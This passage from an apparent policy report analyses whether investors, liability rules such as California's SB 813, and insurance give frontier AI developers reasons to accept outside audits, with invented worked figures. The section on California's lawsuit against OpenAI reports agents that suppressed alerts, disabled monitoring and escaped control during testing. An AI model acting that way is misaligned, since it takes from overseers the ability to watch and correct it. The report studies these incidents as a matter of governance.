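Shareholders may also gain from faster releases. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It must pay most of this even if its sales grow slowly, so a delayed release could worry its investors. Several companies in the private share sale, including Nvidia, Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC, also earn money when developers buy more computing power.

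Fear of missing a profitable investment further weakens investors' demands. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and increased the number offered from 825 million to about 980 million. It could easily have replaced an investor who insisted on an audit. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

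Poor safety ratings do not seem to have deterred investors. According to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development under certain conditions and raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Its revenue was growing very quickly, so the valuation doesn't show that investors welcomed the weaker commitment.

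Investors who know little about a company may take more risk or less. Tomei and colleagues express this as λ = λ₀ × e^(s × I), where λ is the investor's risk aversion, λ₀ is its level when the investor is fully informed, I is how much less the investor knows than the company, and s is how the investor reacts to that gap. When I is 1, risk aversion falls by 39% if s is −0.5 and rises by 65% if s is +0.5. Secrecy makes capital more expensive only if s is positive, but Tomei and colleagues suggest that hype about AI pushes investors toward more risk.

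Lenders have more reason than shareholders to be cautious, because they don't share in the profits of rapid growth but can lose their money if an incident ruins the company. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. A lender could offer a lower interest rate in return for an audit.

Diversified investors, who spread their money over many companies, could have weaker or stronger reasons to care about one developer's safety. They can tolerate the failure of one developer if another succeeds, which may make them careless about any single company. But an industry-wide accident would hurt much of their portfolio. The table compares an investor who owns only the example company with one who owns equal shares of it, its rivals and many other businesses. All figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year for the companies as a whole. The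 table assumes that customers who leave one developer go to another, and that 1,000 of the 3,000 in outside harm from an incident falls on businesses the second investor owns.

| Term | Owns only the example company | Owns its rivals and other businesses too |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales | +20 | 0 |
| Incidents avoided, cost to the company | +6 | +6 |
| Incidents avoided, cost to other businesses owned | 0 | +20 |
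| Fees and staff time | −10 | −10 |
| Leaked secrets | −5 | −5 |
| Adverse finding | −40 | 0 |
| **Balance** | **−29** | **+11** |

The diversified investor favors the audit mainly because customers who leave one developer move to another in the same portfolio. If half of the customers who left after an adverse finding stopped using AI altogether, the investor's balance would fall from 11 to −9.

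An investor with a positive balance still needs a way to press for an audit. A proposal at Anthropic would fail without the founders' support, so large funds would have more influence if they jointly asked for an audit before buying shares or lending money. They would still have no financial reason to count the other 2,000 in harm, because it falls on people and businesses outside their portfolios.

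## Liability and legal protection for audited companies

Customers and investors have little financial reason to care about harm to strangers, but a court can make the developer pay for it. A developer that expects to compensate the people its systems injure has more to gain from finding a fault early. However, the audit report that identifies the fault may later help an injured person win a lawsuit. Legislators have therefore considered proposals to protect audited companies in court, ranging from a small advantage at trial to near-total immunity.

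### How a developer becomes liable

Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence. The injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI certification bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), explains that California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill".

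American courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. In the running example, a serious fault has a one-in-ten chance of causing an incident each year, and an incident costs outsiders $3 billion, so the expected harm is $300 million a year. If a repair would cost $10 million, leaving the fault in place is careless, provided the company knew or should have known about it.

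Under product liability law, even a careful manufacturer can be liable for injuries caused by a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. For design defects, though, many courts ask whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost, which resembles the negligence test. Courts developed these rules for physical goods and have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot to proceed where they concerned the app's design, but this early ruling in one case did not decide whether anyone was liable.

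Causation may be the hardest point to prove when a criminal uses a model to hurt someone. The developer will blame the criminal, and the injured person will have to show that the misuse was foreseeable and that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented it. An audit report could help either side, depending on what the auditor wrote about that safeguard.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that liability suits AI because nobody yet knows which precautions work best. Each company chooses its own precautions, and a court decides on liability once the facts are known. The more harm a bad choice causes, the more the company pays. They think liability matters most for outsiders, who have no contract with the developer that settles who bears the risk. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, though insurance can cover part of the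 gap.

### Why higher damages can change so little

Suppose a change in the law makes the example company pay 1,200 of outsiders' losses from an incident, raising its own cost from 300 to 1,500 (all figures are invented, in millions of dollars a year). Finding faults first now saves it 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,500 = 30 instead of 6, which raises its balance from −29 to −5.

Suppose also that injured people can use the audit report in court. The report gives better evidence to those hurt before the company repaired the fault, so the loss from an adverse finding rises from 200 to 300. The expected cost of such a finding rises from 40 to 60, and the balance falls to −25. Together, the fivefold increase in the cost of an incident and the use of the report in court raise the balance by only 4. The company would accept an audit only if an incident cost it more than 2,750, compared with 1,750 if the report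 could not be used in court.

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. An audit report that described a fault before it injured someone shows that the company knew about it. If the company did nothing, a California jury may add punitive damages on the ground that it consciously disregarded other people's safety. The company's best defense is to have repaired the fault promptly. Evidence rules generally stop an injured person from using a repair made after the injury as proof of negligence, but many courts don't extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair.

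A company that avoids audits so that it won't learn about its faults also risks liability, because negligence covers faults it should have known about. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most tug owners didn't supply radios then, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could reason similarly about a developer that never commissioned an audit, especially once auditors are easier to hire.

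### The protections compared

The table lists the possible protections from weakest to strongest, followed by confidentiality, which can accompany any of them.

| Protection | What the company gains | What an injured person loses | What should forfeit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only its ordinary defenses | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Audit admissible as evidence of care | An expert outsider's account of its precautions | Little, unless the jury gives a shallow audit too much weight | Misleading the auditor |
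| Rebuttable presumption of due care | The court assumes it was careful until shown otherwise | Some valid claims that are too costly to prove | Misleading the auditor; missing a repair deadline; weakening a safeguard after the audit |
| Full safe harbor | Claims fail even if it was careless | Compensation, except in excluded cases | All of the above, and reckless conduct or failure to report incidents |
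| Confidential report | Injured people cannot use the report against it | Evidence that may be hard to find elsewhere | Leaving the fault unrepaired; quoting the report selectively in its own defense |

Weil and Arnold note that a developer accused of negligence may already present its compliance with recommended practices as evidence of reasonable care. A law that makes audits admissible for this purpose therefore mainly gives companies more certainty about a defense they already have.

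A rebuttable presumption of care may also protect companies less than it appears to. In a negligence case, the injured person normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption matters only if it takes unusually strong evidence to overcome. It may not help against a product liability claim that doesn't depend on whether the company was careful. Legislators who want the presumption to attract companies have to specify how much evidence is needed to overcome it.

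A full safe harbor ends the case without the court examining whether the company took care. Its value to the company depends on its exceptions. If it excludes only intentional harm, it protects the company even when the company ignores an obvious danger.

Only a statute can reliably keep an audit confidential, because a contract between a developer and its auditor does not bind a court. Companies sometimes have their lawyers commission an investigation to claim legal privilege, but this can fail. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, after finding that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons even if there had been no lawsuit. Even a statutory privilege usually protects only the report, so injured people can still seek the underlying records and hire their own experts to interpret them.

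### What California enacted and what it dropped

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 by State Senator Jerry McNerney, originally included a safe harbor. The state attorney general would have designated private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. If one of them had certified a system by the time it caused harm, the certification would have been a defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the defense also covered businesses using the system. A company could notice serious faults in certified self-driving software, put cars running it on public roads anyway, and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian killed by one of them.

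In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace this defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption, which was not a demanding test. The versions summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* show that legislators later removed the presumption too when they redesigned the scheme, and the Senate passed the bill without it in January 2026.

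The governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, after a final Senate vote of 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Neither the safe harbor nor the presumption survived. The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, includes a much weaker provision, section 8898.4(b) of the Government Code, which applies to lawsuits alleging that someone's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm. In those cases, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

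A developer can therefore tell a court about its audit, but the court can still find that the developer was careless. The wording doesn't favor either party, so an injured person could equally argue that the audit had alerted the company to a danger. The provision refers to the existence of an audit, not its result, and does not require a designated IVO to have performed it. The law does not keep audit reports out of court, and it lists no conduct that would make a company lose the provision's benefit. The provision is so weak that such a list is hardly necessary, since a jury can disregard an audit in which the company misled the auditor.

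The law also states that failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself, but the failure could still be one piece of evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports that during the debate the California Chamber of Commerce asked whether the bill's standards would be advisory or "de facto regulatory benchmarks". A voluntary standard can easily become a benchmark in a negligence case, because the injured person's lawyer will ask why the company did not follow it.

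SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state has until January 1, 2028 to set its criteria for designating IVOs. Until the state identifies a standard, no audit can qualify under section 8898.4(b), so the law gives companies little reason to seek an audit now.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut enacted Senate Bill 5 on May 27, 2026, as Public Act 26-15, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*. Section 33 created a pilot program in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five outside organizations to check whether companies comply with state laws on AI and data privacy. A policy institute must evaluate the program and recommend what to do next, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026).

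A second law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), has since replaced section 33. The new provisions are substantially similar, according to an analysis published by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

Accounts differ on how certification would affect a company in court. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay critical of IVOs, reports that it would help a company but not shield it entirely. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* describes a voluntary safe harbor whose participants receive a presumption. But the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research reports that the state Senate removed a separate safe harbor program from the bill, so Mondaq may be describing a provision that never became law. Section 47 of Public Act 26-100 now governs the pilot, so it is a more reliable guide for companies considering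 certification than summaries of the earlier bill.

This certificate might do little to help a frontier developer in the most serious cases. For example, proof that a company complied with state AI and privacy laws would not show that it had taken reasonable care to contain a model during a hacking test.

### Fair reward or cheap immunity

Supporters of certification argue that AI changes too quickly for a traditional agency to regulate. A group of academics and civil society experts told the California Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that independent experts could write strong standards and still answer to government, and that legal clarity would encourage people to adopt AI. The argument for adding legal protection is that companies need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, had its own interest in the bill because it hoped to become a certifier.

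The critics mostly accepted that outside checks were useful but objected to giving companies legal protection in return. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already give a company credit for meeting good standards, and that injured people should not lose their rights if a certifier's standards turned out to be poor. Its members have a stake in the matter because they bring such lawsuits. A coalition of advocacy groups imagined an armed drone accidentally shooting down a passenger plane. Under the original bill, the developer of a certified system would have owed the victims nothing unless the developer had intended the crash.

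The committee's own analysis warned that certified companies would do just enough to keep their certificates. Businesses using a certified system would have reason not to investigate its dangers, because knowing about them could make a later accident look intentional. Certifiers competing for clients might also lower their standards. Weil and Arnold add that it would be historically unusual to grant a safe harbor for measures as light as transparency and third-party verification.

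The running example suggests that both sides could be right, depending on the depth of the audit. Suppose mistakes made after the audit have a 2% chance each year of causing another incident of the same size. The company faces this risk with or without an audit, so the risk affects its balance only if the audit brings legal protection. Suppose also that evidence of care eliminates one-eighth of the damages claimed, a strong presumption eliminates half, and a safe harbor eliminates all of them.

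Without an audit, outsiders lose an average of 120 a year and recover 48, which leaves 72 uncompensated. The table shows the results of a thorough audit, which finds every serious fault, and a shallow one, which finds one in ten. The figures apply only if injured people can use the report, and they exclude compensation for injuries before the audit.

| Protection | Company's balance, thorough audit | Company's balance, shallow audit | Outsiders' uncompensated loss, thorough audit | Outsiders' uncompensated loss, shallow audit |
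|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −25 | +2 | 36 | 68 |
| Evidence of care | −22 | +8 | 39 | 74 |
| Rebuttable presumption | −13 | +25 | 48 | 91 |
| Full safe harbor | −1 | +48 | 60 | 114 |

A thorough audit leaves outsiders better off than no audit, even under a full safe harbor, because the accidents the audit prevents are worth more to them than the compensation they give up. With a shallow audit, the safe harbor raises their uncompensated loss from 72 to 114. The company prefers the shallow audit under every rule, and stronger protection makes that audit more attractive because the protection also covers faults the auditor missed.

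Legislators can change this by reserving protection for thorough audits, such as those that meet a minimum assurance level like AAL-2. If a thorough audit gave the company both a presumption and confidentiality in court, the company's balance would be −13 + 20 = +7. A shallow audit without protection would still be worth only +2, so the company would choose the thorough one. Outsiders' uncompensated loss would be 48, less than the 72 without an audit. But people injured before the repair would lose the 20 a year that the report would have helped them recover.

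### What environmental audit laws achieved

American states have tried similar protections for companies that audit their own compliance with environmental rules. Oregon passed the first such law in 1993, and more than 20 states followed. Some laws created a privilege that kept audit reports out of court. Others gave immunity from some penalties to companies that found a violation, reported it promptly and corrected it.

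The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed broad privileges and offered lower penalties instead. Under its current policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit generally has 21 days to report it and 60 days to correct it. If it meets all the conditions, it avoids the punitive part of the fine, but it may still have to pay back what it gained by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

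State environmental audit laws appear to have had little effect on auditing. Morandi (1998), in *State Environmental Audit Laws and Policies*, surveyed manufacturing facilities in states with and without these laws and found no measurable effect on whether facilities conducted audits. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the EPA's policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if state law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Immunity may therefore encourage companies to report what they find, particularly when they also expect inspections.

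The violations that companies themselves reported to the EPA were often minor. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared these violations with those the EPA found by ordinary means and concluded that the typical self-reported case was less serious. If AI developers behaved similarly, a generous disclosure rule might produce many reports of incomplete records and few of dangerous models.

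Findings differ on whether companies that conduct audits or report violations comply better afterward. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) examined Michigan manufacturers that handled hazardous waste. It found that facilities with poor records were less likely to conduct audits, and that the audits had no significant long-term effect on compliance. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities which reported violations to the EPA later improved their compliance and environmental performance. The first study measured auditing and the second measured reporting, and many companies audit without reporting anything. Facilities that choose to report may also already be more determined to improve.

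These results apply only loosely to AI. The environmental laws covered self-audits against fairly specific rules, and mainly reduced government penalties. A frontier developer would be letting an outside auditor judge less settled practices, and it might worry more about damages claims. Still, the studies give legislators reason to doubt that confidentiality alone would persuade many companies to accept an audit.

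### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit's two main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices.

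The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has tested the allegations, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, published about a week after the filing, mentions no ruling.

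OpenAI's prior knowledge is central to the case. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise.

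News coverage of the complaint does not mention the state using outside investigations, such as METR's, as evidence against OpenAI. The company has cited an independent report in its own defense, as proof of an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. The state could still use outside investigations as the case proceeds, for example by seeking the unpublished full review of OpenAI's monitoring system.

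Withholding information has also exposed OpenAI to criticism. The state says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint describes much of what OpenAI provided in response to subpoenas as public information and "self-serving blog posts". A developer that keeps its audit reports secret could face a similar accusation, even if the reports would have helped its case.

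The presumption in the 2025 version of SB 813 would probably not have protected OpenAI from California's lawsuit. It covered claims for personal injury or property damage, whereas California alleges a danger to the public and deceptive business practices. A developer estimating the value of such a presumption should therefore not include savings on lawsuits like this one.

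## Insurance that depends on an audit

A developer that may have to pay large damages can buy insurance against them. Because the insurer will pay for accidents, it has a reason to find out how dangerous the developer's systems are. It could insist on an audit, and charge more or refuse to sell if the result is bad. But a developer whose insurer pays for every accident has less reason to prevent one.

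### From liability to an audit, step by step

A developer insures only against costs it expects to bear, so it must first face liability. Weil and Arnold argue that insurance probably won't work without it. Developers already avoid some liability by contract. OpenAI's standard terms limit what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as copyright claims, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, sponsored the research.

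Insurers can require audits only of developers that seek cover from them. A company rich enough to pay claims itself may not buy it, and one that would go bankrupt after a serious accident has little reason to insure damages it could never pay.

An insurer that sells cover needs to know the risk, but the developer knows far more about it. If the insurer charges everyone the same, the price will be most attractive to the most dangerous developers (adverse selection). Once insured, any developer may take less care (moral hazard). An audit gives the insurer evidence to help it address both problems. Without one, the insurer depends on what the developer tells it. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that insurers now ask for model cards and evaluation results, and that they may later use a company's answers to deny a claim, though only after an accident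 has happened.

Finally, the audit has to affect the premium or whether the company can get insurance at all. In the running example (all figures are invented, in millions of dollars a year), the company's balance rose to −5 when an incident cost it 1,500 and injured people could not use the audit report in court. That balance includes a gain of 30 from incidents the audit would prevent. If an insurer pays for every incident and charges the same premium with or without an audit, the insurer gets that 30 and the company's balance falls to −35.

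| Insurance | Company's gain from avoided incidents | Premium discount for an audit | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +30 | 0 | −5 |
| Full cover, flat premium | 0 | 0 | −35 |
| Full cover, small discount | 0 | +8 | −27 |
| Full cover, discount equal to the insurer's saving | 0 | +30 | −5 |
| No cover without an audit | +30 | 0 | −5, plus the value of being insured |

The audit saves the insurer 30 in expected claims, so the insurer can afford a discount of up to 30. Even the full discount only restores the incentive that the flat premium removed, so the company still refuses the audit.

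Insurers can achieve more by refusing to cover unaudited companies. A company that declines the audit then bears the expected loss of 30 itself and loses any business that requires insurance. If the example company needs proof of insurance to win contracts that would earn it 15 in profit after the premium, its balance rises to +10.

*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, says that smaller AI vendors need insurance to win business contracts, and need safeguards to get insurance. All three authors had ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such insurance. Dattani also sat on the board of METR, a possible auditor.

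### Exclusions and the regulators who approved them

Many business policies neither include nor exclude AI, which is known as silent cover. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that silent cover may account for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. The estimate comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report that AIUC wrote with researchers from insurers, Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations. AIUC would gain customers if businesses decided their ordinary policies were inadequate.

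Insurers have begun preparing to remove this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for the American market, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further, proposing to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a business could lose its cover under that wording merely because someone suing it mentioned AI.

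By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to a news report that CSIS cites. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, but says insurers have so far put few of them into use. In October, Marsh, the largest insurance broker, which makes its money by arranging cover, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

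These exclusions mainly concern businesses that use AI, so they affect frontier developers indirectly. A hospital that loses its cover for AI errors may buy less AI or ask for better evidence that the AI is safe. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, expects the insurers' retreat to push the industry toward clearer safety standards. Those standards would increase demand for audits if insurers restored cover for audited systems, but an exclusion that applies to every system regardless of its safety gives developers no reason to accept an audit.

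### Specialist cover and the standard tied to it

AIUC offers the clearest example of insurance that depends on an audit. Its founders include former employees of Anthropic and METR. Fortune (2025) describes its plan to combine insurance, auditing and certification for AI agents. AIUC insures only customers certified against its own standard, AIUC-1, with outside evaluations every quarter. According to CSIS, it covers each customer for up to $50 million.

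An AIUC-1 certificate covers the safety and reliability of an AI agent, not a frontier developer's wider practices. AIUC also has mixed incentives when it sets the standard, because making it stricter would reduce claims but exclude potential customers.

Other sellers offer different kinds of cover. Armilla insures against AI errors, poor performance and regulatory violations for up to $25 million. Testudo, which entered the market in January 2026, covers lawsuits against businesses that use generative AI. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed target.

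Armilla is a managing general agent, meaning insurers have authorized it to sell policies and set terms on their behalf. With such an agent, the insurers normally pay most of the claims, while the agent earns commission. Anyone relying on the agent's safety checks therefore has reason to ask how much it would lose if the checks were wrong.

Insurance policies can also exclude the systems that most need examination. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. Frontier developers cannot fully explain their own models, so a black-box exclusion could leave them with very little cover.

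### Why frontier developers mostly carry their own risk

OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in insurance coverage for emerging AI risks in October 2025. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, and CSIS reports that the money came from Anthropic's own funds.

Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, says in the Hindustan Times article that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he benefits from talk of a shortage. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic, a buyer, similarly warns in its registration statement that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

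With limits this low, a premium discount cannot pay for an audit. In the example, the audit removes a 2% yearly chance of an incident. With a limit of 50, this saves the insurer an expected 0.02 × 50 = 1 a year, and with a limit of 300 it saves 6. The audit costs the company 10 in fees and staff time, not counting the risk of leaks or an adverse finding. The saving of 30 in the earlier table required cover for the full 1,500.

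A small policy can still lead to some outside scrutiny. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often run simulations to see how likely an AI system is to make errors, which amounts to a "de facto audit". It also reports that major developers buy specialist policies partly to reassure regulators and investors. But an insurer risking $50 million has little reason to pay for a deep examination of a trillion-dollar company.

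Developers can also insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers its parent's losses. OpenAI has reportedly considered one. A captive has no independent reason to demand an audit, because its owner controls it and ultimately bears its losses. The richest developers may not need one. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, although it has promised much more to its computing suppliers.

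Insurance for executives could be more effective, since it protects their personal wealth. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny this cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the White House Accord. The risk of losing cover might make executives act on reports, but it might also make them discourage staff from putting problems in writing.

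### Underwriters Laboratories and the case for compulsory cover

In the 1890s, American fire insurers were paying for fires caused by electricity, then a new technology. In 1894 they backed a testing laboratory, the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The insurers wanted accurate tests because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, and its mark appears on billions of products.

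Supporters of IVOs cite UL as proof that private certification works, but law professor Gabriel Weil argues in the AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers. He argues that UL can take manufacturers' money today because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they demand strict tests. Customers of frontier AI would not demand equally strict tests, since much of the harm falls on outsiders.

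The comparison has limits that Weil doesn't discuss. Fire insurers covered the buildings, so they paid for a fire even if nobody could prove that a wire manufacturer had been careless. A developer's liability insurer pays only when the developer is legally responsible. Electrical fires were also common enough that insurers could tell fairly soon whether the tests worked, but serious AI accidents may be too rare for that.

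Weil proposes that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and ensure that insurers could pay. Insurers would judge the developers' safety, using their own specialists or outside evaluators. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company, and a major training run or the release of a model's weights would require a new assessment. Unlike the safe harbors in some IVO proposals, the scheme would give developers no protection from lawsuits. Weil compares it to car insurance, where insurers pay for injuries to pedestrians and therefore fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

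Compulsory insurance would matter most for a developer too poor to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the law makes the example company liable for all 3,000 of outsiders' losses, which brings its total cost from an incident to 3,300, but it would go bankrupt after paying 500. By preventing incidents, an audit would then save the company only 0.02 × 500 = 10, and its balance would be −25. If it had to insure against the rest, at a premium that reflected the risk, an audit would save it 66. Its balance would rise to +31, and it would accept the audit.

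Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones. Disclosure would remove the main attraction of a private insurance audit, the confidentiality of adverse findings. With full liability and compulsory cover, the example company would still accept the audit unless the loss from publishing a fault rose from 200 to more than 355.

### What insurers did for cybersecurity

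All of this assumes insurers would find out how safe each developer is and charge accordingly. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt they would, because they didn't in cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help that market grow. Officials hoped insurers would learn which protections worked and reward customers for using them, as fire insurers reward customers for installing sprinklers.

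Insurers instead relied mainly on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. Most insurers based their prices on a customer's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower the premium, much like the flat premium in the example. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, surprised insurers, and they raised prices sharply.

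Poor data was part of the problem, because companies kept many attacks secret and attackers changed their methods whenever defenses improved. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting details of an incident if injured people could use them in court. They expect AI insurers to behave similarly, because AI systems are even harder to assess and an insurer trying to win customers in a growing market will skip expensive checks. They conclude that governments should require audits and incident reports directly.

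Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require protections such as multi-factor authentication. Trout works for AIUC, though he says he finished the underlying research before joining. Riedenstein, who has no stated tie to an insurer, also credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

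Trout also argues that crude pricing has some value, because a premium based on size rises as a developer expands, which discourages reckless growth, and because cyber insurance has been profitable despite crude pricing. But profits don't show that customers became safer, and Schwarcz and Wolff already accept that crude pricing can keep insurers solvent. A premium based only on size also gives a developer no reason to accept an audit. The spread of multi-factor authentication, which insurers achieved by making it a condition of cover, is better evidence for Trout. It suggests that refusing to insure unaudited developers would work better than offering them a discount.

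Trout concedes that insurers can sometimes save more by hiring lawyers than by improving safety. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An AI insurer could similarly prefer an auditor who put little in writing. To address this, Trout proposes requiring more transparency by law.

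Careful assessment may be more practical for frontier AI than for ordinary cyber insurance, because there are only a few developers and their policies could be very large. An insurer that stood to save $30 million a year could easily pay for a $1 million audit. At today's coverage limits, it would have much less reason to pay for one.

### Losses too unfamiliar, connected or large to insure

Insurers normally use past losses to set prices, but they have few AI losses to work from. The known ones range from 812 Canadian dollars over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, in which generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Two of the failed tests concerned the largest possible loss and how much less the insurer knows than its customer.

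Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had much of an accident record. Insurers can set a cautious price and charge more when a system is hard to evaluate, which would reward developers for being open. Trout notes that insurers can also test an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail, which is much cheaper than testing a reactor that way.

By the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected one serious incident per 400 or so years of reactor operation, which Trout says proved roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. However, private insurers had been unwilling to cover commercial reactors until Congress created a federal backstop in 1957.

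Losses that share a cause are a harder problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of an AI accident in a given year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely receive more than 20. If all the businesses use the same model and the danger comes from a single flaw in it, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then receive 1,000 claims at once. An executive at the broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. An audit can make such a flaw less likely, but any flaw that remains could still cause all the claims at once.

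The largest losses would exceed any insurer's capital. Weil compares them to the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He accepts that an insurer that could never pay for such a catastrophe has little reason to account for it when setting premiums. He therefore proposes additional measures, such as making every frontier developer pay part of the cost when one of them causes a disaster. He also argues that precautions against insurable accidents, such as containing models securely during tests, would help prevent catastrophes.

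*Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches a way to divide large losses. According to CSIS, private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, and an industry fund would cover losses up to the low tens of billions. The government would pay only for losses above that, so insurers and developers would still lose money in a disaster and have a reason to prevent one.

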